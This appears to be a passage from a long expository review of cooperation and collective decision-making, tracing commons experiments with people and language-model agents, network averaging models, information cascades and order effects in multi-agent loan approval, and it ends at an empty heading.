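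In the laboratory experiments of *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner asked whether people can keep commitments that no outside authority enforces. Eight people each received 10 or 25 tokens per round and divided them between an investment with a fixed return and a common pool that paid less per token as more tokens went in. If X tokens go into the pool, the group's net yield is proportional to X(72 − X), which is highest at 36 tokens. At equilibrium each person puts 8 tokens in the pool, and the total of 64 yields about 39 percent of the maximum.

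Ostrom's survey gives the yields for people with 25 tokens, as percentages of the maximum:

| Condition | Net yield | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 21 | |
| One discussion | 55 | |
| A discussion before every round | 73 | |
| Fines, no talking | 37 | 9 |
| Fines and one discussion | 85 | 67 |
| Discussion, then a vote to adopt fines | 93 | 90 |

A single discussion more than doubled the yield, even though the experimenters did not enforce promises. Standard game theory predicts that such talk will make no difference, because anyone can break a promise. Fines without discussion left the groups worse off than no fines, because people paid to fine one another too often. The last row covers only groups that voted for fines, and they may have been more cooperative to begin with. The temptation to cheat also mattered. People with only 10 tokens had less to gain from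 cheating, and repeated discussion raised their yield from 34 to 99 percent.

Each round of these experiments began with a fresh pool, so overuse in one round didn't reduce what was available in the next. The experiments are evidence about communication and rules, but they don't test whether people can manage a stock that regrows.

### GovSim

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested language models on a stock that does regrow. Their simulation, GovSim, uses the lake from the example above and adds a rule that the stock collapses permanently if it falls below 5 tons. Five copies of one model privately choose how much to catch. Their catches take effect together and become public, and then the agents discuss them freely. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic. Each model had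 five runs in each scenario.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

These models are now outdated, but comparing them still counts against the fixing thesis because the same rules applied to all of them. With four of the eight weakest models, the agents took an average of 20 units each in the first month, which used up the whole stock. Agents can talk only after the catch, so these agents had destroyed the resource before they could say anything to one another.

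Piatti and colleagues therefore removed the discussions only for the four models that had survived in more than a tenth of their runs. Without discussion, overuse rose by 22 percent. In most of the discussions that did take place, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level. Discussion matters for these models, but the experiment did not test whether it matters for models that fail in the first month.

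The team also tried an old test from moral philosophy, asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Survival time rose by an average of 4 months. But the sentence gave the agents the actual sustainable amount, which left them less to calculate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the moral question from the effect of the number.

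Other evidence also suggests that arithmetic was a large part of the problem. When models chose a catch on their own, even the best chose a sustainable one at most 30 percent of the time, and models that did better on this test made the resource last longer in groups. *Cooperate or Collapse* attributes most of the failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of a catch.

Objectives also mattered. In another test, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent. However, the newcomer had not seen the group's history, so its instructions may not explain the whole drop.

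### Reasoning models and public goods

If poor reasoning caused most of these collapses, models that reason better should do better. Experiments with public-goods games have complicated this expectation. In such a game people pay into a common fund instead of taking from a common stock. With N players, an endowment of e tokens each and contributions c, player i receives

π_i = (e − c_i) + α × (c_1 + … + c_N) / N

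where α is greater than 1 but smaller than N. In the version that Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave to groups of seven identical agents, e was 20 and α was 1.6. If all seven share one fund, each token produces 1.6 tokens for the group and returns only 0.23 to the agent that paid it. In every round the agents could also choose between a fund whose members may reward and punish one another and a fund without sanctions.

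Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason at length before answering, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and it contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69 percent of its choices. One o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. The prompts set no goal, so this objective came from the model.

The main finding, that reasoning models cooperate less, is less certain than the gap suggests, because the models compared differ in much besides reasoning. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with the reasoning setting, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the high setting had only one run. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) made a cleaner comparison by testing GPT-4o with and without instructions to reason step by step. In a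 game played once by groups of four, GPT-4o cooperated much less often when it reasoned first, and also when it reconsidered its answer.

These results are compatible with GovSim's, because better reasoning can help or harm the group depending on what the agent wants and what the rules reward. An agent that thinks carefully discovers that a large catch from GovSim's lake now leaves it fewer fish later, but also that it keeps more in a one-round public-goods game by giving nothing.

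### Newer experiments with shared stocks

More recent work has mostly changed GovSim instead of rerunning it, which makes progress since 2024 hard to measure. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes both the discussions and the sentence about everyone doing the same. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses GPT-4.1 and three other models, combines several measures into one weighted score. All GovSim agents have equal rights, but *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool. A higher score in one of these games than in the original would not by itself mean that newer models manage a stock better.

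The experiment closest to Ostrom's question is *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), in which five agents in a shared fishery write and vote on their own rules. They can fine an agent for a large catch, move resources between agents or expel a member. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which the whole community survived was 22.5 percentage points higher with self-government. Under severe scarcity, this advantage disappeared. The agents proposed but then voted down laws that would have saved the group, including laws to remove members.

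Whether those votes were a mistake depends on the objective. In the harshest setting, the harvest cannot feed all five agents, so unless they have saved enough beforehand, the group must reduce its demand or let someone starve. Agents that refuse to expel a member may be reasoning badly about the fish, or they may care more about keeping everyone. *Draining the Energy Commons* avoids part of this confusion by first calculating whether a planner in charge of all the agents could sustain the resource. If the planner could not, the collapse isn't evidence of poor cooperation.

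*Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026) reports a large effect from changing only how agents coordinate. Six identical agents, all instructed to maximise their catch, played 35 rounds of Fishbanks, a fishing game from MIT. In one version, they shared their decisions and reasons with their neighbours. In the other, they also shared statements about how they would act if conditions changed, and software combined these statements before the next decision. Both groups drove the stock from about 2,500 fish to under 200. The first group's stock stayed low, at 29 fish, while the second group's recovered to 701. The second group also caught more fish, 4,480 against 3,454. This fits Ostrom's view that selfish users can do better under different arrangements. But the protocol comes from Chopra's own group, and Chopra does not say how many runs the figures cover.

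An informal test with a more recent model shows how easily people confuse different kinds of shared supply. In *The agents, they just want to talk*, the blogger snats gave five copies of GPT-5.6 a common pool of tokens and told them to live as long as possible. The agents raced to empty the pool, and in a later run one took 1,750 tokens from another. The blogger calls this a tragedy of the commons. However, in the run whose refill schedule the post gives, the pool received 1,000 tokens at fixed times, regardless of how much the agents had taken. An agent that took less could leave more for the others but could not make the supply grow, so the agents were competing over how to divide the tokens.

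The available evidence supports one of Ostrom's central points, that communication and self-made rules can help people conserve a shared stock, and extends it to language models. It doesn't establish that current models will conserve a stock without such help. *Draining the Energy Commons* also cites 2026 experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice.

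### When every agent wants the stock to last

Suppose all five agents fishing the lake want the largest catch it can supply forever, but wrongly believe that the remaining fish multiply by 2.5 each month. They conclude that 40 tons are enough to refill the lake, so they take 60 tons, or 12 each. If they keep taking that much, the lake fails in the third month, as in the first table. An observer who saw only the catches could not tell these agents from selfish ones.

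| The agents want | They know that the fish double | They believe in growth of 2.5 and never check the stock |
|---|---|---|
| A catch that lasts | The lake lasts | It fails in month 3 |
| The largest catch this month | It fails in month 1 | It fails in month 1 |

The agents preserve the lake only if they have both correct information and an objective that gives them a reason to use it. Because both are necessary, the result can't be divided into a part due to information and a part due to the objective, which is the joint thesis.

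Checking the stock prevents the collapse even if the agents never correct their belief about growth. In the second month they find 80 tons. They still think leaving 40 is enough, so they take the other 40, and the lake returns to 80 every month. They lose a fifth of the possible catch. If they also notice that 40 tons grew to 80, they learn the true growth rate and can refill the lake.

When individual catches are hidden, the agents can still work out the total. A lake that starts the second month with 80 tons must have had 40 left, so the agents took 60 between them. But they can't tell whether all five took 12 or four took 10 and one took 20. This matters because telling them the correct limit would be enough if they had all misjudged it, but if one agent is taking twice as much as the others, their restraint may only leave more for it.

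An agent in doubt should leave a margin, because taking too much does far more harm than taking too little. If each agent takes 9 tons, the group gives up 5 tons a month. If each takes 11, the lake fails in the fourth month. Piatti and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 Turbo agents tended to propose limits below the sustainable level. This is sensible for agents that can't be sure of the arithmetic or of one another.

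The practical way to tell the two failures apart is to supply the missing information and see whether the group recovers. GovSim's agents survived 4 months longer once they had the sustainable figure, so many of their collapses were at least partly failures of information. In a laboratory experiment with people by Moir (1995), described by Ostrom, the organisers told everyone which joint strategy would earn the group the most, but investment in the common pool changed only in the next round and then returned to its earlier level. The agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* also knew the rules and the history, and those that gave nothing could explain how this benefited them.

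Distrust, rather than greed alone, could explain Moir's result. Someone who is willing to hold back if the others do may still take more because they expect the others to cheat. Facts about the resource don't change that expectation, but a promise can, especially if the group later sees that most members kept it. Ostrom thought this was a main reason discussion worked so much better than announcing the best strategy.

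## Observation networks: how behaviour spreads by who sees whom

People who share a resource may use less of it once they see others doing so. But agents that can see one another can copy overuse as easily as restraint. The observation network can therefore change what a group does even when every payoff stays the same. In the simplest model, each agent repeatedly averages the opinions it can see.

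### A model of repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the model in 1974. Each of n agents starts with a number, such as an estimate of how long a job will take. In every round, all the agents replace their numbers at the same time with a weighted average of the numbers they see, including their own:

p_i(t) = T_i1 × p_1(t − 1) + … + T_in × p_n(t − 1)

T_ij is the weight agent i puts on agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If agent i cannot see agent j, T_ij is zero. The observation network therefore determines which weights can be above zero, and the agents' response rules set their sizes.

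Suppose four agents are connected in a star, where the hub sees all three leaves and each leaf sees only the hub. The hub gives a weight of 1/2 to its own estimate and 1/6 to each leaf's. Each leaf gives 1/2 to its own estimate and 1/2 to the hub's. The job takes 60 minutes, but the hub's first estimate is 100.

| Round | Hub | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
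| 1 | 80 | 75 | 80 | 85 |
| 2 | 80 | 77.5 | 80 | 82.5 |
| 3 | 80 | 78.75 | 80 | 81.25 |

The group settles on 80 minutes. If all four agents had put equal weight on everyone, they would have agreed on 70.

When a group reaches a consensus in this model, the consensus is a weighted average of the opening numbers. An agent's weight in it, its influence, equals the sum of the influences of the agents that see it, each multiplied by the weight they put on it:

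s_j = s_1 × T_1j + … + s_n × T_nj

If the hub's influence is h, the leaves have 1 − h between them, so h = h/2 + (1 − h)/2, which gives h = 1/2. Each leaf has 1/6. Under equal mixing, every agent would have 1/4. The hub has more influence partly because the agents count its estimate more than once. After the first round, the leaves' estimates already include the hub's initial estimate, but the hub averages them in as if they were new evidence.

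The consensus in a star network depends on how much weight agents give each other as well as on who sees whom, even when every agent aims to be accurate. If each leaf puts weight a on the hub and the hub puts weight d on all the leaves together, the hub's influence on the consensus is a/(a + d). In a star of 100 agents where a is 0.01 and d is 0.99, the hub's influence is 1/100, the same as each leaf's. If the hub instead puts only 0.01 on the leaves, its influence rises to 1/2, although each leaf still gives it a weight of only 0.01.

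Some groups never reach a consensus. For example, two agents that each adopt the other's last number will swap numbers forever. Agents do reach a consensus if information can travel from each agent to every other and the network's structure doesn't produce a repeating cycle like this one.

### When a large group finds the truth

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when a large group of such agents converges on the truth. They assumed that the agents' initial views are independent and correct on average, though each contains some error. They found that the group converges on the truth only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Otherwise that agent's error still affects the group's final view, however large the group becomes.

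The variance of the consensus shows how much this matters. If each opening view has variance σ², the consensus has variance σ² × (s_1² + … + s_n²). With equal influence this is σ²/n, which falls towards zero. In the star with weights of one half, it is

σ² × [1/4 + 1/(4(n − 1))]

This never falls below σ²/4, so a star of a thousand agents is slightly less accurate than four agents with equal influence.

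If all links are mutual and agents divide their attention equally, an agent's influence is proportional to its number of links. A large group then misses the truth only if one agent keeps a fixed share of all the links however large the group grows. In other networks, the number of links can be a poor guide to influence. Golub and Jackson describe a line of agents in which each puts most of its weight on the agent in front. Suppose that weight is 90 percent, with the other 10 percent on the agent behind, and the first agent puts its 90 percent on itself. In a long line, the first agent then has about 89 percent of the influence, even though only one other agent sees it.

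They also give two conditions that together are enough for a large group to reach the truth. Small groups must not receive vastly more attention than they give, and they must pay some attention to the rest of the population. The line meets only the first condition.

Copies of one language model probably violate the assumption that errors are independent. No observation network can average away an error that every agent starts with. If the opening errors each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the consensus stays above ρσ² however many copies take part, even if they all have equal influence.

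### The spectral gap

Some disagreements fade faster than others. In the star above, the hub agrees with the average leaf after one round, while the differences among the leaves only halve each round. The slowest disagreement to fade determines how quickly the group reaches consensus. Each round multiplies it by |λ₂|, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix T in absolute value. (The largest is always 1 and corresponds to the consensus, which no longer changes.) The spectral gap is 1 − |λ₂|, so a larger gap means faster mixing. In the star, the gap is 1/2.

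Weakly connected clusters have a small gap. Suppose two clusters of equal size hold different views, and each agent spreads 95 percent of its weight evenly over its own cluster and 5 percent evenly over the other. Disagreements inside a cluster disappear in one round. The difference between the clusters shrinks by only 10 percent a round, so it takes about seven rounds to halve.

These slow clusters still give every agent equal influence, so a large group of this kind will find the truth. If everyone instead adopts one agent's view, the group agrees after one round and is exactly as accurate as that agent. Golub and Jackson point out that we can't tell whether a group is right from how quickly it agrees.

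### More observation in six games

The DeGroot model has no payoffs, so it can't show whether spreading a behaviour is good for the group. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested this in 20-round games with ten identical agents running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The agents could not send messages. Each knew its own history and received an anonymous summary of the last round, such as the number of agents at a bar. After the first round, the researchers added links that let particular agents see the past actions, but never the payoffs, of particular others. All ten agents still played one common game, so the links changed the observation network but not the interaction network.

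The study covers 1,080 runs of six games, with 12 runs for each game and condition. The first experiment varied the number of random links from 0 to 90, the number at which every agent saw every other agent. The table gives the group's total payoff, with each round weighted 5 percent less than the one before. For sum guessing, it instead gives the total distance from the target as a negative number.

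| Game | Rules | No links | 90 links | Rank correlation with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Take a safe 10, or pay 8 to try an unknown option worth 24 | 1,823 | 2,031 | +0.89 |
| Sum guessing | Ten numbers must add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 | +0.35 |
| Stag hunt | Hare pays 12; stag pays 20 if all ten choose it, otherwise 0 | 2,082 | 2,408 | +0.06 |
| Public goods | Contributions of 0 to 20 tokens are worth five times as much to the group | 9,299 | 5,514 | −0.60 |
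| Threshold public goods | A project pays the group 400 a round once it has received 800 tokens | 3,628 | 2,793 | −0.24 |
| El Farol | The bar pays 10 if at most six come, otherwise −2; home pays 1 | 192 | 125 | −0.54 |

In the first three games, the choices that attract an individual agent are broadly good for the group, and observation helped in all but the stag hunt, where it made no reliable difference. In the last three, an agent can gain at the others' expense by contributing little or crowding the bar, and observation lowered the group's payoff. The payoff did not always fall steadily as links were added. In the threshold game, the total fell to 3,057 with 40 links, recovered to 3,572 with 70, then dropped to its lowest value with 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that observation spread free-riding but also helped agents coordinate on reaching the threshold.

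The payoffs imply that agents in the public-goods game contributed about 13 of their 20 tokens a round without links and about 6 when everyone could see everyone. Yet the links revealed only individual contributions, since agents could already calculate the average from the pool total in the anonymous summary.

When the peers an agent could see had contributed one token more on average, the next change in the agent's own contribution was 0.38 tokens higher, controlling for its previous contribution and those of the peers it couldn't see. Its response to the unseen peers was close to zero, although their tokens were worth just as much to it. Copying alone doesn't explain why contributions fell, because averaging brings contributions closer together without lowering them overall. The agents must also have tended to lower their contributions, perhaps by giving a little less than the peers they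 could see.

The El Farol agents tended to move away from what their observed peers had just done rather than copy it, so the damage probably came from many agents avoiding the same crowd at once, as the drivers did in the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues. All the El Farol groups also did badly by a simple standard. Ten agents flipping coins would earn about 510 on average, and ten that always stayed at home would earn 128. The prompt told the agents that going was usually the better choice, which may have kept attendance too high in every condition.

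### Who should see whom

The second experiment kept the number of links at 40 and changed their arrangement. In the hub network, some agents have far more links than others, while in the regular network all have the same number. The expander is designed to spread information quickly, and the barbell consists of two dense clusters joined by a bridge. With pure averaging, a disagreement between the barbell's clusters would take nine or ten rounds to halve, while disagreements in the other networks would take one or two.

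Arrangement made little difference in the first three games. The researchers found no significant effect in sum guessing or the stag hunt, and in the discovery game the best and worst networks were less than 2 percent apart. The other three games gave these payoffs:

| Network | Spectral gap | Variance in number of links | Public goods | Threshold public goods | El Farol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
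| Hub | 0.34 | 6.4 | 8,870 | 3,567 | 163 |
| Expander | 0.40 | 3.6 | 8,032 | 3,425 | 151 |
| Regular | 0.44 | 0 | 8,761 | 3,135 | 124 |
| Barbell | 0.07 | 0.2 | 6,189 | 3,110 | 110 |

The barbell had the lowest average in all three, between 13 and 33 percent below the best network. Ilami and Heydari think each cluster settled into harmful behaviour by itself and the bridge carried too little outside information to correct it.

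This fits the public-goods game, where the barbell did far worse than the rest, but it fits the other two games poorly. In those games, the regular network, which mixes fastest, did almost as badly as the barbell, with differences well within the margin of error. The ranking there follows how unequal the agents' numbers of links are. This may be because identical agents see different things when their links are unequal, which helps them act differently, as random numbers did for the agents choosing between two servers. Four networks are too few to test this guess. Ilami and Heydari don't attribute the results to any single network property, because clustering, mixing speed and the distribution of links all change together in such small groups.

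In all three games, even the best arrangement of links scored slightly lower than no links at all, though chance may explain some of these gaps.

Ilami and Heydari list several other limits. They tested one model and only one congestion game, and ran each condition only 12 times. In a third experiment, they compared opening links early in the game with opening them late, and found no difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They describe the split between the two groups of games as a regularity in one population of agents. A rank test of the split gave a p-value of 0.05, the lowest possible with three games in each group. They also adjusted the games in pilot runs until information could make a difference, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to ordinary tasks.

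### Why clusters can protect cooperation

The barbell's failure seems surprising given a well-known result in evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when more successful individuals leave more copies. In a population where anyone may meet anyone, defectors earn more than cooperators and replace them. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, placed individuals on a network where each interacts only with its k neighbours. A cooperator gives up c for each neighbour, and the neighbour gains b. Selection can then favour cooperation if b/c exceeds k.

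Suppose a block of cooperators borders a block of defectors on a ring, where each agent has two neighbours (k = 2), and let b = 3 and c = 1.

| Position | Payoff | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside its block | 2b − 2c | 4 |
| Cooperator at the border | b − 2c | 1 |
| Defector at the border | b | 3 |
| Defector inside its block | 0 | 0 |

In each step a random individual dies and its two neighbours compete for the empty place. The neighbour that earned more has better odds of filling it. If the border cooperator dies, a cooperator that earned 4 competes against a defector that earned 3. If the border defector dies, a cooperator that earned 1 competes against a defector that earned 0. The cooperator has better odds in both cases, so the block of cooperators tends to grow. In general, the cooperator earns more in both cases exactly when b/c is greater than 2.

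The network protects cooperators only in combination with a suitable rule for spreading. Suppose that, with the same ring and payoffs, an individual first reproduces, with better odds for higher earners, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. The border now moves according to which of the two individuals beside it reproduces. The cooperator there earns 1 and the defector earns 3, so the defectors advance. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection never favours cooperation under this rule.

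In the ring, a strategy spreads because it earned more. Ilami and Heydari's agents saw actions but not payoffs, and tended to follow whatever was common among the peers they saw. Ilami and Heydari attribute the barbell's failure to this difference, because without selection by payoff, a cluster strengthens whatever behaviour already prevails in it. Selection by payoff doesn't require births and deaths. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that cooperation can also spread when individuals copy successful neighbours, though b/c must then exceed k + 2.

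But showing payoffs to the agents in the barbell would probably not have saved cooperation. In the ring, cooperators benefit from having cooperators next to them, because each individual interacts only with its neighbours. In the barbell, all ten agents shared one pool equally. The agent that contributed least in any round therefore earned most, whichever cluster it belonged to, and agents that copied the highest earner would have copied the free-rider.

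The two results also concern different properties of a network. The rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues depends on the number of neighbours, which averaged four in all four of Ilami and Heydari's networks. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extended the theory to networks with unequal links by calculating an effective number of neighbours. For these reasons, the barbell's failure does not refute the older result.

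*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of research on human and AI networks, cites an experiment in which learning from payoffs sustained cooperation among language-model agents. The review also describes a similar dependence between network and response rule in groups that search for solutions. Networks that spread information quickly worked best when agents followed the majority, because this rule preserved a variety of solutions for longer. When agents copied the best solution they could see, slower networks worked better, because fast ones made the whole group settle too early. This supports the joint thesis, since the best network and the best rule depend on each other.

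### Seven agents check a claim

Agents that judge facts have no reason to free-ride, but they can still copy one another's mistakes. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) had groups of seven agents decide whether 448 claims checked by the website Snopes were true. In the centralised groups, one agent was the hub. The others reported to it directly or through two intermediaries, and its answer counted as the group's. In the distributed groups, each agent exchanged answers with two to six others for up to ten rounds.

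Each agent gave an answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason. Code then combined the answers with a confidence-weighted version of DeGroot averaging. If y is 1 for "false" and 0 for "true", p is the confidence and the sums run over the agents that agent i can see, its score is

s_i = [α p_i y_i + (1 − α) Σ p_j y_j] / [α p_i + (1 − α) Σ p_j]

A score of at least 0.5 became the answer "false". The number α sets how much an agent relies on itself. Most groups did best with α at 0.75:

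| Accuracy | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Star | 80% | 82% | 80% |
| Hierarchy | 75% | 78% | 79% |
| Ring, two neighbours each | 75% | 79% | 78% |
| Everyone sees everyone | 78% | 85% | 83% |

The centralised and distributed groups were about equally accurate. Among the distributed groups, those with more links were usually more accurate and agreed after 3.2 to 3.8 rounds, compared with 5.1 to 5.8 for those with fewer links. However, Han and colleagues also found that GPT-4o groups with more links and less self-reliance made a larger share of their mistakes with high confidence.

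Centralised groups were 82 percent accurate when GPT-4o was the hub and GPT-3.5 ran one branch of the network, and 77 percent accurate when the two models were exchanged. The other branch always used the same model as the hub, so these figures don't isolate the hub's contribution. Hubs also agreed more often with the branch that shared their model. Han and colleagues read this as a bias towards similar reasoning, but copies of one model would often give the same answer even if they ignored each other.

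Some of the figures deserve caution. In the star, the accuracy of the outer Llama agents ranges from 62 to 80 percent as α changes, even though α cannot affect them because they answer once and see nobody. Groups also usually agreed fastest with α at 1, even though the formula then ignores the other agents. This is probably because agents still read their neighbours' answers and reasons in every round before stating their own, so α controls only part of the influence between them.

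One example shows how much agents can change each other's answers through text. Seven agents that all saw one another considered the claim that spiders run towards people for protection when they sense danger. At the start, four correctly called it false, with confidence between 0.59 and 0.63, and the other three were less sure, at 0.55 to 0.58. By the third round, all seven agreed that it was true, with confidence between 0.71 and 0.80.

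The averaging formula can't have caused this by itself. Applied to the opening answers, it leaves the four correct agents unchanged whatever the value of α, and at low values it switches the other three to the correct answer. The agents must have changed their own answers after reading the others' reasons. According to Han and colleagues, they kept encountering a plausible but weak argument that spiders head for the nearest cover, which might be a person. The observation network let that argument reach everyone, but it spread only because the agents found it persuasive. Agents that answer one after another can settle on an early mistake without any such argument, just by following the first few answers. Here, all seven agents answered before seeing anyone else's answer, and a vote on those opening answers would have been right by four to three.

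## Chains and committees: how order and voting rules change a joint decision

Agents that decide one after another can lose a correct majority even without the kind of discussion that misled the seven fact-checkers.

### The information cascade

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that a cascade can form even when everyone reasons correctly, because following earlier decisions can be each agent's best choice.

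Suppose eleven agents have to judge whether a software update is safe. The update is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each agent runs its own test, which gives the right result 70 percent of the time, and the tests' errors are independent. Each agent tries to judge correctly. They announce their verdicts in turn, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the earlier test results.

1. The first agent has only its own test, so it announces the result.
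2. The second agent can infer the first agent's result. If its own result is the same, it repeats the verdict. If not, the two results cancel out and both verdicts are equally likely to be right, so it flips a coin.
3. Suppose the first two verdicts are both "unsafe", but the third agent's test says "safe". The update is still unsafe with a probability of 57 percent, so the agent announces "unsafe". It would have done so whatever its test showed, so its verdict gives the fourth agent no new information. The fourth agent and all later ones therefore face the same choice and follow too.
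4. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out, and the third agent starts afresh.

When the first verdict is right, the second agent repeats it with probability 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. The first two verdicts are therefore both right with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. By the same reasoning, they are both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. Otherwise the process restarts, so the group settles on the right verdict with probability

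0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 0.753

| How the eleven agents decide | Chance that the final decision is right |
|---|---|
| One agent decides for everyone | 70% |
| In turn, and undecided agents flip a coin | 75% |
| In turn, and undecided agents follow their own test | 84% |
| All vote independently, and the majority wins | 92% |

If the first two tests are wrong and the other nine are right, agents that decide in turn may all announce the wrong verdict, while agents that vote independently reach the right one by nine to two. The agents, their objectives and their tests are the same in both cases.

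The two middle rows differ only in the response rule. An undecided agent is equally likely to be right whether it flips a coin or follows its test, but following the test makes its verdict more informative to the agents after it. This benefit is an externality, so an agent that cares only about its own accuracy has no reason to prefer following the test.

Cascades are also fragile because agents that join one add no information. A verdict that 200 agents have repeated is still only 75 percent likely to be right, so a newcomer whose test is right 80 percent of the time should reject the verdict if its own result differs.

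The cascade forms because agents see verdicts without the evidence behind them. If they published their test results instead, the eleventh agent would have all eleven results and would be right 92 percent of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when each test is wrong more often than right. If each test were right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of eleven would be right in just 25 percent of cases. Voting also helps less when the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

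Language models usually pass on their reasons along with their conclusions, but this does not always stop errors from spreading. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in several multi-agent systems and measured how many agents adopted it. In systems arranged as a chain, the error spread from one agent to the next.

### Four roles in 24 orders

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, tested how the order of agents affects credit approvals. They generated 5,760 artificial loan applications, one for every combination of 12 names, 5 credit scores, 4 visa statuses, 3 incomes, 4 ages and 2 loan sizes. Four copies of one model played a Regulator, a Data Scientist, a Risk Manager and a Consumer Advocate, each with a fixed prompt. The agents assessed each application one after another, and each saw the full outputs of those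 before it, including their reasons and confidence. The last agent's decision was final.

Four roles can take turns in 24 orders. The researchers tested all 24 with two Llama models (3 billion and 70 billion parameters) and eight of the orders with Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters).

| Model | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Agreement between agents | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
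| Llama 3B | 36.4% | 95.4% | About 90% | About 20% |
| Llama 70B | 71.5% | 93.2% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |
| Qwen 72B | 71.5% | 93.0% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

The order alone changed the approval rate by 59 percentage points with the small model and by over 21 points with each large one. The main text also gives a range of 14 points for large models, but the full results in the appendix do not support that figure. The approval rate was lowest when the Risk Manager went first and highest when the Data Scientist did.

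Copies of one model that read the same application often reach the same decision independently, so high agreement alone is weak evidence that later agents follow earlier ones. But with Llama 70B, the agents within each order almost always agreed, and at least 1,250 applications must have received different decisions in the strictest and most lenient orders. The later agents must therefore have followed the earlier ones. Bajaj and colleagues do not define "error correction", so the last column of the table is harder to interpret.

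The near-perfect agreement also conflicts with another of their claims. If the agents agree in 99.9 percent of cases, the last decision almost always matches the first. The first agent sees only the application, as it would if it worked alone. Approval rates should then vary across orders about as much as they do between the strictest and most lenient roles working alone. But Bajaj and colleagues write that the roles' separate approval rates differed much less than that, and they give no figures for them.

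On either reading, order matters here because the roles judge applications differently and the role that goes first has more influence. Four agents with identical prompts would produce the same results in any order, apart from chance. Bajaj and colleagues argue more generally that a system's structure matters more than the models in it. In their results, sensitivity to order fell by almost two thirds between the two Llama models, even as agreement rose, which conflicts with their claim that this sensitivity does not shrink with scale.

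Small changes in wording could also influence later agents. When an earlier agent used a hedged phrase such as "slightly elevated but acceptable", later Risk Managers denied 23 percent more applications than when it described the same data neutrally.

Timing can matter too. The two agents that swapped numbers forever in the averaging model would have agreed after one step if they had taken turns. In *Effects of Interaction Topology and Activation Regime in Several Multi-Agent Systems* (2000), Axtell compared simulations in which every agent acted once per period with ones in which agents acted a random number of times. The group results were often indistinguishable but sometimes differed significantly.

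### A judge over four opinions

In the other arrangement that Bajaj and colleagues tested, the four agents assessed each application separately, and a fifth copy of the model made the decision as judge. This removes the effect of speaking order, since the four agents do not see one another's opinions. But the judge must still read the opinions in some order, and the experiment did not test whether that order matters.

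With Llama 3B, the system approved 98.3 percent of applications, compared with an average of 81.4 percent when the agents took turns in a chain. It approved 95 percent of applicants with low credit scores and all of the others, so its decisions barely distinguished applicants by risk. In the chain, the same model approved 73 percent of applicants with low scores and 88 percent of those with high ones. With Llama 70B, the judge approved 75 percent of applicants with low scores and 90 percent of those with high ones, and its overall rate of 81.7 percent was close to the chain's average.

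A fairness audit could easily miss the small model's failure. A common measure, demographic parity, compares approval rates between groups. If a lender approves 98.3 percent of all applicants, the rates for two groups of equal size can differ by at most 3.4 points, however poor the decisions are.

Bajaj and colleagues think the small judge tended to approve when the four opinions conflicted. But the judge and the four agents changed size together, so the weaker opinions could also have caused the problem. Testing a large judge with small agents, and a small judge with large agents, would separate these explanations. Replacing the judge with a majority vote would show how much the judge contributed.

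### Talking before voting

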